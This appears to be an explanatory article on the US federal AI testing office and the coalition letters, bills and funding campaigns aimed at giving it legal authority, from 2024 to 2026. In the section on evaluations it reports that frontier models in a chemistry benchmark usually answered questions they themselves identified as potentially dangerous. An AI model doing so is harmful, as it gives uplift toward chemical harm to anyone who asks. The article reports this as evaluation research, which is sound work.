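# Coalitions lobbying Congress for legal authority over frontier AI evaluation

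## The federal AI testing office and what a law would add

Since 2024, technology companies, trade associations, universities, researchers and advocacy groups have asked the United States Congress to write federal testing of the most capable AI models into law. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, already carries out such tests. It was called the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) until 2025 and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency that does not regulate. The executive branch set up the office, and as of 6 December 2026 Congress had not given it a statutory basis. American companies voluntarily let it test their unreleased models. Some campaigns have asked Congress to make the office permanent, some to increase its funding, and some to require developers to submit their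 models before release.

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Bills usually define them by the amount of computation used in training, often with a threshold of 10^26 operations. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill of July 2026, would instead cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

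### What an evaluation involves

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold. The simplest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that every model answers under the same conditions. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, published a benchmark it had built with the federal office. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 chemistry questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis. Experts selected them because the same procedure might yield a useful material or a harmful one. The benchmark is meant to measure "uplift", the help a model gives beyond what the user already knows.

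Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the questions. The models typically answered about half correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%. Their judgements of how dangerous a question was differed widely from the experts', and they usually answered even the questions they identified as potentially dangerous. Scale does not publish the questions, because a model that had seen them in training could score well without having the underlying ability.

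Other evaluations give the model a task and let it act. The UK AI Security Institute, the office's British counterpart, found that Anthropic's Mythos model could run a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability, work that would take a person 20 hours. CAISI's own programme, as NIST (2026) outlined it in March, had four parts:

- automated tests of general ability in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics
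- national security tests of cyber, chemical and biological capabilities
- rapid assessments of Chinese frontier models
- tests of how well AI agents, models that carry out tasks with some independence, withstand new kinds of attack

CAISI draws on other agencies for the national security tests through the TRAINS Taskforce. NIST lists the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health among the taskforce's founding participants. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

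How much an evaluator learns depends on which version of the model it gets. A public chatbot may refuse a question about nerve agents, which shows that its safeguard worked once but not what the model could explain if someone got around it. Developers therefore frequently give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Ordinary customers cannot buy these versions, so the office depends on developers to provide them.

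### From AISI to CAISI

In 2023 the Biden White House issued an executive order on AI that called for "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations". In response, the Commerce Department set up the U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI) within NIST. The institute's first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, followed on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company signed a memorandum of understanding that gave the institute a framework for access to major new models before and after release. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to advise both companies on possible safety improvements. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, describes the memoranda as not legally binding.

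President Trump rescinded Biden's order in 2025, but the office survived. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick changed its mission and renamed it CAISI, dropping "Safety" from the name. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations" had been imposed under the guise of national security for too long. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers and focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It was also to assess foreign AI systems, check them for backdoors, and represent American interests against what the department considered burdensome regulation abroad.

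Voluntary testing continued under the new name. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's directions and had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

The office took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in the autumn of 2026. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reported that an executive order of late September told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications and other non-statutory documents. The duties listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page match those of 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The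 bills and letters of 2026 mostly use the name CAISI.

CAISI is a unit of NIST with no act of its own, so neither renaming needed a vote in Congress, and closing the office would not need one. NIST itself has statutory authority. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, lists the provisions of the US Code behind NIST's work, including its basic authority and its power to ask manufacturers to take part in voluntary product standards.

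### Four things Congress can grant

Supporters of "codifying" CAISI, or writing the existing office into statute, may want the law to give it any of four things: legal existence, money, a right of access to models, and power to act on test results.

The most modest thing a law could add is a legal basis for the office. A statute would name the office and list its duties, and only another statute could take them away. According to MeriTalk, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, argued at a January 2026 hearing that it was "unhealthy" for each new administration to create its own agency, and that the work needed a long-term mission. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds that a statute would give the office some insulation from political pressure and might help it recruit. Legal status would not by itself place new obligations on developers. The Senate Commerce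 Committee's text of the Future of AI Innovation Act of 2026 establishes the office under a title whose heading begins with "voluntary".

Funding is separate from legal authority. CAISI has no statute of its own but receives about $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). An office established by law can also have almost nothing to spend. A June 2026 text from the House Science Committee would allow the Commerce Secretary to study what additional authority the center should have and, as a separate item, how much funding it should receive.

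A right of access would oblige a developer to hand a model over, and it is doubtful that any existing law provides one. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) considered the statutes a president might try. They quickly dismissed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act of 1934 because courts would probably reject the stretched readings required. They spent longer on the Defense Production Act of 1950 because Biden had relied on it in 2023 to require model testing. Title I of that act lets the president direct companies to accept and prioritize contracts necessary for national defence. Title III offers loans and grants for producing critical goods. Title VII comes closest because it allows the government to gather information from industry, but Ball and Frazier read it as a power to inspect books, records and premises for weak points in supply chains.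 They concluded that compelled disclosure of a model does not fit neatly anywhere in the act.

The Trump administration's scheme avoids the problem because it is voluntary. Its order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, provides for developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Tech Policy Press noted that the order rules out interpreting it to create mandatory licensing or preclearance. The order also gives the leading technical role to agencies other than the testing office. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) use a classified test of cyber capabilities to set the threshold for which models are covered.

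The last grant, power to act on results, would let an agency delay or forbid a release, or demand changes. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, combines this power with compulsory access. Before release, developers would have to give the NSA their models, along with information on training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days to review them and could take 30 more. Developers would then generally have to carry out its recommendations before release, though they could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The government would hold both powers, but the models would go to the NSA rather than CAISI.

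Testing and the power to act are already separate. In June 2026 Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain approval before foreign nationals could use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of export control law unprecedented. CAISI had apparently tested the Mythos model days earlier, but Transformer found little sign that the results influenced the decision.

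The episode also gives companies a reason to want legislation, because a statute that lets the government block models can also specify when it may do so. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that same month that the government should be able to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein contrasted that proposal with the Commerce Department's letter, which he called "standardless".

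The first two grants would not let CAISI test a model before release if the company refused. Suppose Congress establishes CAISI by law and doubles its budget. A company plans to release a new model in three weeks, and CAISI's director asks for a copy with the safeguards off. The company declines. CAISI has the staff and test questions to evaluate the model, but the director cannot order the company to provide it or seek a penalty for refusing. CAISI can test the public version after release, but by then anyone who wants to misuse the model also has access to it.

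The refusal would matter less for an open-weight model, which anyone can download. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, after its release in June 2026 and did not need a testing agreement to obtain it. The office can therefore be more certain of access to a published Chinese model than to an unpublished American one.

Ball and Frazier think such a refusal is unlikely because no company wants to be the one that skipped a federal test shortly before a wave of cyberattacks, and because cooperation may spare the industry a mandatory regime. They therefore propose a voluntary window of two or three weeks, which needs no new legislation. The record of agreements and completed evaluations supports them so far. Gottheimer argues that voluntary testing cannot substitute for national security oversight. Who is right depends on what a company would do if a test threatened to delay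 a valuable release. The 40 voluntary evaluations are weak evidence on that question, because nobody had to impose a delay on an unwilling developer.

### How a proposal becomes law

Congress normally creates programmes and pays for them in separate laws. An authorization establishes a programme and may set a ceiling on its funding, while an appropriation provides the money from the Treasury (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). For example, the committee's *Defense, 2027* summary describes $202.9 billion for military pay and benefits, enough to fund a 3.6% pay rise "consistent with" the separate defence authorization bill. If a law authorized a larger budget for CAISI, appropriators would still have to provide the money. The appropriators can also constrain the authorizing stage. In June 2026 a House rule that ties bills to their funding ceiling stopped an attempt to authorize more money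 for CAISI, according to Transformer.

A newly introduced bill goes to the committee or committees responsible for its subject. Gottheimer and Lawler's bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Intelligence Committee. If a committee takes up a bill, it holds a markup, where members amend the text and vote on it. Obernolte's bill to put CAISI into law passed this stage in the House Science Committee on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The full House and the Senate must then pass the same text, and the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto.

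Most bills never become law, and any still pending lapse when the two-year Congress ends. An earlier version of the Future of AI Innovation Act cleared the Senate Commerce Committee by voice vote in 2024 but went no further. Its sponsors reintroduced the bill on 26 February 2026, MeriTalk reported. The current Congress ends in January 2027, when Democratic majorities take over both chambers.

Supporters of a stalled measure often try to attach it to a larger bill that Congress can hardly refuse to pass, usually the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets defence policy each year. Congress enacted an earlier AI law, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, as one division of the NDAA for fiscal year 2021. One proposal before the current U.S. Congress to establish CAISI begins by amending the 2020 act. In November 2026, lawmakers were trying to attach limits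 on AI chip exports to the fiscal 2027 NDAA, with support from the leaders of both parties in the House, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

A measure that takes this route doesn't need its own floor time, but the few members who negotiate the final text decide its outcome. Both chambers' versions of the fiscal 2027 bill contained provisions to let the armed services repair more of their own equipment. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reported that the chair of the House Armed Services Committee still doubted that major reforms would survive.

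### What coalitions do, and what a signature means

A coalition letter is a public letter in which several organizations make a shared request to Congress. They usually send it to the lawmakers who control the next step, such as committee chairs before a markup or party leaders before the NDAA is finalized. An endorsement is narrower, since an organization is declaring support for a particular bill. The sponsor can cite it to colleagues as evidence that the bill has support outside Congress.

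Groups can also try to change a bill before its sponsors commit to the text. In June 2026, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a broad AI bill as a discussion draft, a version circulated for comment before it is introduced. A safety group promptly objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In November, Trahan published a section-by-section summary of a revised bill before the text came out, which gave outside groups another chance to seek changes.

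Some organizations go further and write model bill text that a member's staff can adopt or adapt. Policy roadmaps serve the same purpose but are less specific. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, issued one in November 2026 that called for mandatory incident reporting, AI liability rules and government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

An organization that signs a letter publicly commits itself to the request as worded, but takes on no legal duty. It need not spend money on lobbying or support a bill that the letter does not name, and signing a letter in favour of federal testing does not commit a developer to submitting its own models. A signatory may even sign a second letter that makes a conflicting request, though this would somewhat damage its credibility.

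Signatories can also have different reasons for signing. At the January 2026 hearing, Obernolte wanted CAISI in statute because its model evaluations would equip the regulators of individual industries. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, agreed that Congress should codify the office, but he wanted it to focus on technical standards. Both could have signed the same one-sentence request. A developer could sign it too, on Ball and Frazier's reasoning that a working voluntary system is the best protection against a compulsory one. An advocacy group could sign it because it sees a permanent office as the first step towards a compulsory system.

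## The 2024 letters to authorize the AI Safety Institute

In July and October 2024, coalitions of companies, universities and advocacy groups wrote to Congress asking it to authorize the AI Safety Institute (AISI), the office that became CAISI a year later. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that campaigns on technology policy, and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association, led both letters. The July letter had 49 signatories and the October letter had 66. A letter in April had asked Congress to fund the institute rather than give it a legal basis.

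A committee in each chamber approved a bill that would have authorized the institute. Negotiators then left the institute out of the annual defence bill, and both committee bills expired when the 118th Congress ended.

### The July letter

ARI and ITI sent the first letter on 29 July, two days before the Senate Commerce Committee marked up an authorization bill. They addressed it to the committee's chair, Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State; its senior Republican, Ted Cruz of Texas; and their counterparts on the House Science Committee, Frank Lucas and Zoe Lofgren. The signatories asked them to "prioritize authorizing" the institute within NIST. They did not endorse a particular bill, name a budget or ask for any power over developers.

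Most of the signatories' case concerned ordinary businesses that might use AI. They argued that many companies saw the technology's potential but held back because they were unsure of the risks. A retailer, unlike a large AI developer, usually cannot write its own tests, so it needs guidelines from someone it trusts. The institute could bring developers, customers and researchers together to write those guidelines, and more companies would then adopt AI.

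The evidence for this was thin. The signatories cited a December 2023 survey in which 52% of small businesses named data privacy as a barrier to adopting AI and 50% named uncertainty over regulation. Those figures show that small businesses were worried, but not that authorizing a testing office by law would have reassured them. The letter also pointed to NIST's Privacy Framework, a voluntary guide to handling personal data, which users had praised as a "market differentiator". The praise came from companies that had chosen to use the framework and agreed to appear on NIST's website.

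The signatories also argued that a statute would preserve a voice for "companies of all sizes" in writing standards. They were referring to the institute's consortium of more than 200 organizations, which NIST had launched in February 2024. The Federation of American Scientists (2024), a member of the consortium, repeated this argument when it announced that it had signed. The coalition warned that without an institute, the United States could lose its lead in AI standards to "allies and adversaries alike".

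The letter contains little about dangerous models. It mentions capability evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but only as topics on which the institute was writing guidelines. It presents NIST's lack of regulatory power as an advantage. Yet the signatories included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute, both of which campaign on severe risks from AI. In *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress* (Gastfriend, 2024), ARI's president, Brad Carson, also kept to the commercial theme, calling authorization a way to strengthen the "already existing federal framework" and to lead the world on AI innovation.

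### The October letter

By 21 October the committees had acted, and the coalition wrote to the leaders who controlled the House and Senate floors: House Speaker Mike Johnson, House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and Senate Republican leader Mitch McConnell. It asked them to enact authorizing legislation before the 118th Congress ended in about ten weeks.

This time the signatories named two bills, the Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178) and the House's AI Advancement and Reliability Act (H.R. 9497). They favored neither and asked the chambers to agree on a final text that would write the institute into law and give it resources.

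In July the signatories wrote mainly about voluntary standards, but in October they wanted an institute focused on research and on "pre-deployment testing and evaluation" of the resilience and safety of AI systems. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that signed both letters, also listed pre-deployment testing among the institute's main tasks in its notice, *Letter in Support of AI Safety Institute Authorization*. The signatories still did not ask Congress to make such testing compulsory.

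The argument about cautious small businesses had almost disappeared. The coalition instead stressed that other governments were setting up their own AI safety institutes and could end up writing the rules, and that a law would give "much needed certainty" to NIST's role. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute*, Carson called authorization the most important AI policy Congress could pass that year. ITI's president, Jason Oxman, asked Congress to authorize the institute "permanently", which only one of the two bills would have done.

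### Who signed

The coalition grew between the letters, mostly by adding companies. The groupings below are approximate because a few organizations, such as the Alliance for Trust in AI, could belong in more than one.

| Type of signatory | July | October |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and investors | 20 | 38 |
| Trade associations | 4 | 7 |
| Universities and university centres | 5 | 4 |
| Nonprofits, research groups and professional societies | 20 | 17 |
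| **Total** | **49** | **66** |

Thirty-eight organizations signed both letters, counting the two branches of the nonprofit Inclusive Abundance as one. They included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with smaller AI companies such as Clarifai and Cohere. Carnegie Mellon University, Drexel University and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley also signed both, as did several groups that favour stronger safeguards, including Encode Justice and the Center for AI Policy.

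Of the 28 newcomers in October, 22 were companies. They included the chipmakers Intel, AMD, Micron, GlobalFoundries and Samsung's American subsidiary, and the defence contractors Lockheed Martin and General Dynamics Information Technology. Four were trade associations, including TechNet and the Consumer Technology Association. The only new nonprofits were SeedAI and Thorn, which works against child sexual abuse online. The share of signatories that were businesses or their associations rose from about half in July to more than two thirds in October.

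Anthropic and Google also appear only on the October list, but they had supported authorization earlier. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024), a page dated 6 September, lists both among the bill's 11 endorsers, alongside OpenAI, Scale AI, ARI and ITI. With Google and Anthropic, the October letter had the backing of most leading American developers, though Elon Musk's xAI signed neither letter.

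Eleven organizations that signed the July letter did not sign the later one. They included the Future of Life Institute, the Free Software Foundation, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence and the quantum computing and AI company SandboxAQ. The lists do not show why. An organization might have dropped out because it disliked the new text or the bills named in it, or because it did not reply in time.

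### What the two bills would have done

Cantwell and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced S. 4178 in April 2024. Republicans Marsha Blackburn, Roger Wicker and Mike Rounds were among the other sponsors. In the House, Jay Obernolte introduced H.R. 9497 on 9 September with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and the leaders of the Science Committee. The committee approved the bill two days later by voice vote, with amendments, according to Tech Policy Press.

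The table compares the Senate bill as the Commerce Committee reported it with the House bill as its sponsors introduced it.

| | S. 4178 | H.R. 9497 |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the office | AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Advancement and Reliability |
| Deadline for setting it up | 90 days after enactment | None, and only if Congress provides money |
| Mission | Help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI | Advance the measurement of AI's reliability, security and safety, and support voluntary standards |
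| Testing | The institute assesses systems from public or volunteered information; a separate programme offers voluntary tests | The center may evaluate and benchmark what AI can and cannot do |
| New enforcement power | None | None |
| Information from companies | Exempt from public disclosure; only the company and the institute may see confidential material | No level of government may use it to regulate the company that shared it |
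| Expiry | None for the institute; seven years for the testing programme | Six years |
| Funding | No amount | $10 million for fiscal 2025 |

Both bills proposed to establish the institute in law, and the House bill also set a ceiling on its funding for one year. Neither gave the government a right of access to models or the power to delay a release. The Senate bill refers to "foundation models", which it defines as models trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks. Neither bill singled out frontier models by the computation used to train them.

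#### Testing

The first version of the Senate bill included more testing. The April text of the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* told the institute to work with partners to "perform regular benchmarking and capability evaluations". It also listed evaluating the effects of foundation models after other companies had retrained them. Before the markup, Cantwell and Young replaced that text with the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2024), which they put to the committee. Under the substitute, the institute would assess AI systems and "support" red-teaming, but its main mission was to help others develop best practices.

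The more demanding tests moved to a programme that NIST would run jointly with the Energy Department. It would use the national laboratories' computers and expertise, and classified facilities if necessary. The bill told it to give priority to security problems such as:

- AI that can carry out cyberattacks on its own
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- threats to critical infrastructure and energy security

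The bill would give companies that sell foundation models "the opportunity to voluntarily test" them there. It stated that nothing in that part of the bill required anyone to disclose information.

H.R. 9497, the *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024*, describes testing more directly but makes it optional, listing evaluations first among the things the center "may" do. The bill would require the center to assess how AI could threaten economic or national security. Neither bill uses the phrase "pre-deployment" for the office's work, so the October signatories were asking for something the bills permitted but did not mention.

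The Future of Life Institute found both bills weak on direct government testing. Its *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* notes that much of the language is indirect. The Senate's institute would be "supporting" and "coordinating", while the House's center would study how to test as well as run tests. The group wanted the office to run its own tests because government experts could do some work that companies were unlikely to do. It preferred the House bill's broader mission and the Senate bill's detailed testing program, and thought relying on voluntary cooperation would limit both bills.

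#### Limits on regulation

The two bills protected companies in different ways. If a developer showed NIST a test in which its model gave useful help with a chemical weapon, H.R. 9497 would have barred federal, state, local and tribal agencies from using that information to regulate the developer. The Future of Life Institute called this rule "highly risky" because it would apply even if the information revealed a danger that needed urgent action.

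The rule is clearly meant to encourage voluntary disclosure, since companies have good reason to disclose nothing if they expect their disclosures to lead to penalties. But H.R. 9497 goes further than that purpose requires. It has no exception for emergencies, and it extends to state agencies that played no part in the testing. An agency could presumably still act on evidence it gathered itself, but it might lack the expertise or access to gather any.

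S. 4178 left regulators freer but made information harder to share. The company would decide what counted as confidential, and only the company and the AI Safety Institute could see that material. The Future of Life Institute accepted an exemption from public disclosure as fair in a voluntary scheme, but it wanted an exception so that the AI Safety Institute could warn the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security about a threat. Read literally, the confidentiality clause would have made it difficult for the office to work as it does now, with more than ten agencies taking part in national security tests.

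Other provisions addressed concerns about overlapping work and burdens on innovation. The Senate bill required the Commerce Secretary to avoid duplicating research by the Energy Department or industry, and it required a study of federal rules that impede AI innovation. The House bill required the center not to unnecessarily duplicate NIST's existing laboratories. Both bills barred any new enforcement authority.

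#### Money and staff

The signatories of the October letter asked for resources, but S. 4178 did not specify an amount for the institute. H.R. 9497 authorized $10 million for a single year, about what CAISI now receives without a statute. The Future of Life Institute considered that too little.

The same group criticized the House bill for limiting the office to 15 staff and the Senate bill for limiting it to 30. That appears to be a misreading, because the numbers apply to a special power that lets NIST hire critical technical experts, and neither bill capped the number of ordinary employees. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024), describes this power as a way to hire outside the normal process. The House bill extended it from 2027 to 2029, while the Senate bill doubled the number of experts and extended it to 2035.

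### Cruz's objection

The Senate Commerce Committee took up S. 4178 on 31 July. In his opening statement, which appears in the committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, Cruz attacked the whole group of AI bills under consideration. He said that wealthy AI entrepreneurs exaggerate the dangers of their products, and that their companies then place former employees in government, where they write rules for "responsible" AI. The companies applaud the new bureaucracy, he said, and the rules end up protecting them from smaller competitors while innovation moves to China.

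Cruz called this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the government bodies that oversee it. He wanted AI legislation to be "incremental and targeted", and gave as an example his own bill against sexual deepfakes, which the committee approved the same day.

Cruz objected that S. 4178 extended President Biden's 2023 executive order and its regulatory ideas. According to Communications Daily's *Senate Republicans Suggest Trump Should Rescind Biden's AI EO* (2024), he also argued that the bill would help agencies enter international agreements secretly and bring in European-style regulation. The Biden administration had been promoting an AI agreement with Britain and other partners, and Cruz said it had given Congress no details.

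Cantwell replied that such agreements were nonbinding and promoted American interests abroad. She also defended the institute's kind of work, saying that government standards written with the private sector were "the main reason why we lead in innovation today", according to Nextgov's *Party line differences emerge over AI oversight, international partnerships* (2024).

Cruz proposed several amendments, and two passed. According to Transformer, one required the president to issue a directive against federal policies that call for AI systems to be "designed in an equitable way" or for developers to assess the systems' effects on different groups. The other, a response to his complaint about former industry employees, barred temporary fellows from inherently governmental work and subjected them to annual audits.

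The committee rejected his amendment to rescind Biden's order 14 to 12, along party lines. It also rejected an amendment that would have required both chambers to approve international AI agreements before agencies signed them. Young was the only Republican to vote against it.

The most drastic proposal, from Cruz, would have replaced the entire bill with a 10-year moratorium on the AI regulations in Biden's order, those in the White House's AI Bill of Rights, and anything similar. Axios (2024) reported the day before the markup that the amendment had no co-sponsors, and in December that no other senator had supported it. Cruz was less isolated than this suggests, since every Republican who voted sided with him on the narrower question of whether to rescind the order.

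After these votes, the committee approved S. 4178 by voice vote (Senate Commerce Committee, *Executive Session*, 2024). A voice vote does not show how many members objected. At the same session, seven members opposed the CREATE AI Act, a bill on shared computing for AI research, in a recorded vote.

### How authorization failed

Supporters expected to use the defence bill, the NDAA, to authorize the institute during the lame-duck session between the November election and the new Congress in January. On 20 September, the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee, Jack Reed and Roger Wicker, filed a package of 93 amendments to take into negotiations with the House, according to Akin's *Senate Leaders File NDAA Package with AI Provisions* (2024). Wicker was a sponsor of S. 4178, so at least one of the senior negotiators supported that bill.

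The election then gave Republicans the Senate and Donald Trump the presidency, but Republican support for the institute did not immediately end. NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation* found members of both parties optimistic about making the institute permanent, with Republicans the most optimistic. There was also a new reason to hurry, because Trump had promised to repeal Biden's order and the institute might not survive without it.

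Schumer and Johnson had been negotiating a wider package of AI measures to attach to the NDAA. Axios (2024) reported that the package was not in the final text the armed services committees released on 7 December. Schumer said that he and Johnson had agreed to pass AI legislation by the end of the year but that Senate Republicans walked away after the election. Axios attributed the failure to a few Republican holdouts in the Senate, including Cruz.

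These accounts are compatible. Cruz had opposed the bill since July, and the election gave his objection more force. In July he was the senior member of a minority that lost 14 to 12. By December he was about to become chairman, and his party could expect to write its own AI legislation within weeks. Because a few negotiators decided what went into the NDAA, support from Young and Wicker could not make up for his opposition.

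The institute's subject matter does not seem to have kept it out of the defense bill. The negotiators accepted a measure authorizing up to $500 million for regional technology hubs, a civilian programme. They also included several AI provisions, but these concerned military use. Mintz's *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions* lists pilot projects on biotechnology and manufacturing, a course on AI, and work on using AI for audits. One provision close to evaluation directed a Defense Department council to identify AI models that could threaten national security if an adversary gained access to them.

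Congress passed the NDAA on 18 December. The same day, Cantwell formally reported S. 4178 to the full Senate, four and a half months after the committee had approved it, and the budget office delivered its estimate for H.R. 9497. Both steps came too late to help, and the bills lapsed when the Congress ended in early January. Cantwell later said her committee's AI bills "kind of got stuck in the lame duck", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

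### Young's reply

Young told Axios in December that he would reintroduce the bill. Since he and Cantwell had settled on the idea, he said, "there has never been a person that has offered a substantive objection to it". He was willing to edit or rename the bill.

As a statement about the bill, this is wrong. Cruz's objection concerned what the bill would do. He had objected in July that agencies could make international commitments without the approval of Congress. S. 4178 has a subtitle on international cooperation that directs NIST and the Energy Department to seek alliances with like-minded governments on AI standards, and it does not require Congress to approve them. Cruz proposed a specific remedy, which the committee debated and put to a recorded vote. The remedy may have been a poor one. Cantwell thought it would deprive the government of the flexibility it needed to form alliances,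 and the bill already favoured standards developed in the United States.

Young's claim is better supported if he meant the institute itself. In his statement, Cruz did not identify any test that the government should not run or any voluntary guideline that would harm a company. He called S. 4178 a step towards heavy regulation, but the text gives little support for that. The bill creates no enforcement authority and does not require developers to submit to testing. The Future of Life Institute, which wanted more government oversight, complained that the same provisions were too weak.

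Cruz could answer that voluntary standards tend to become compulsory, because a later Congress, a state or a court might treat the institute's guidelines as the measure of responsible conduct. That worry is reasonable for any standards body, and H.R. 9497 partly addressed it by restricting the regulatory use of information that companies shared. Cruz did not develop the argument in his July statement, which relied on arguments about motives and comparisons with Europe.

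His claim that the bill extended Biden's approach is partly true. The institute existed because of the order, and a statute would have protected it from a president who had promised to repeal that order. Many of the institute's duties, including red-teaming and the labelling of AI-generated content, were already part of the Biden administration's programme. Cantwell slightly overstated the opposite case when she told the committee that the order was not in any of the bills before it. The committee's reported version of S. 4178 cites the order once, in a provision on access to public datasets.

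But Republicans could oppose the order and still want the institute. The party-line vote implies that Young voted to rescind Biden's order on the same day he helped pass S. 4178. Trump later rescinded the order but kept the office, which continued to test models under a new name. The House bill had left "Safety" out of its proposed center's name nine months before Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed the word from the institute's name.

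The lists of signatories offer some evidence on the charge of regulatory capture. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft publicly supported the bill, which fits Cruz's account. But organizations with little to gain from protecting large developers also supported it. EleutherAI, a nonprofit that releases open models, signed both letters, and Hugging Face, which hosts open models for download, signed in October. Small competitors can also decline a voluntary test, so it does less than a licence to keep them out.

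The danger of industry influence was more real in an amendment by Young that Cruz did not single out. The amendment would have set up a nonprofit foundation to raise private money for NIST's work. The Future of Life Institute warned that companies could use donations to influence the institute's priorities, and that Congress might treat the gifts as a reason to cut its budget. The group recommended close oversight of any project the foundation funded.

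Young and Cantwell reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act in February 2026. The new version would authorize the office under the name Lutnick gave it, CAISI, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). By then Cruz chaired the committee that would have to consider the bill.

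## Letters asking Congress to fund the testing office

Coalitions have also asked the congressional spending committees for more money for AI work at NIST, including the testing office, in letters sent in April 2024, May 2025 and April 2026. ARI helped lead the first two letters and is listed first among the signatories of the third. Congress has allowed the office up to $10 million a year since fiscal 2024. It has not yet settled the amount for fiscal 2027, which starts on 1 October 2026.

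### The April 2024 letter

Five organizations led the first letter, dated 23 April 2024: ARI, Public Knowledge, the Federation of American Scientists, the Center for AI Safety, and BSA | The Software Alliance, a trade association. They asked the House and Senate appropriations committees to grant NIST's budget request for fiscal 2025, which included about $48 million more for AI research, standards and testing. The AI Safety Institute, then a few months old, would have shared this money with other NIST programmes.

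About 100 organizations signed the letter supporting NIST's funding request, roughly twice as many as signed the first authorization letter three months later. *Leading Technology Advocacy Organizations Urge Congress to Support NIST Funding Request* (Gastfriend, 2024) lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta as signatories, but not Anthropic or Google. Groups that often oppose large technology companies also signed, including Public Citizen, Fight for the Future and the American Civil Liberties Union. The Federation of American Scientists (2024) posted an announcement with more than 80 names on the day of the letter. Thirteen more signatories, all companies or investors, joined later.

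The request was easy to sign because it endorsed a sum the agency had already asked for and did not commit anyone to a bill. BSA's chief executive, Victoria Espinel, praised NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that helps companies identify and manage risks. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, spoke of reducing the dangers of AI and keeping American leadership. Both wanted more funding for NIST, but only Hendrycks mentioned the institute.

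The signatories also objected to Congress cutting NIST's overall budget by more than 10% for fiscal 2024, which happened just as the agency was taking on the institute. Dan Correa, who led the Federation of American Scientists, called it a "shortsighted mistake" to "pinch pennies now".

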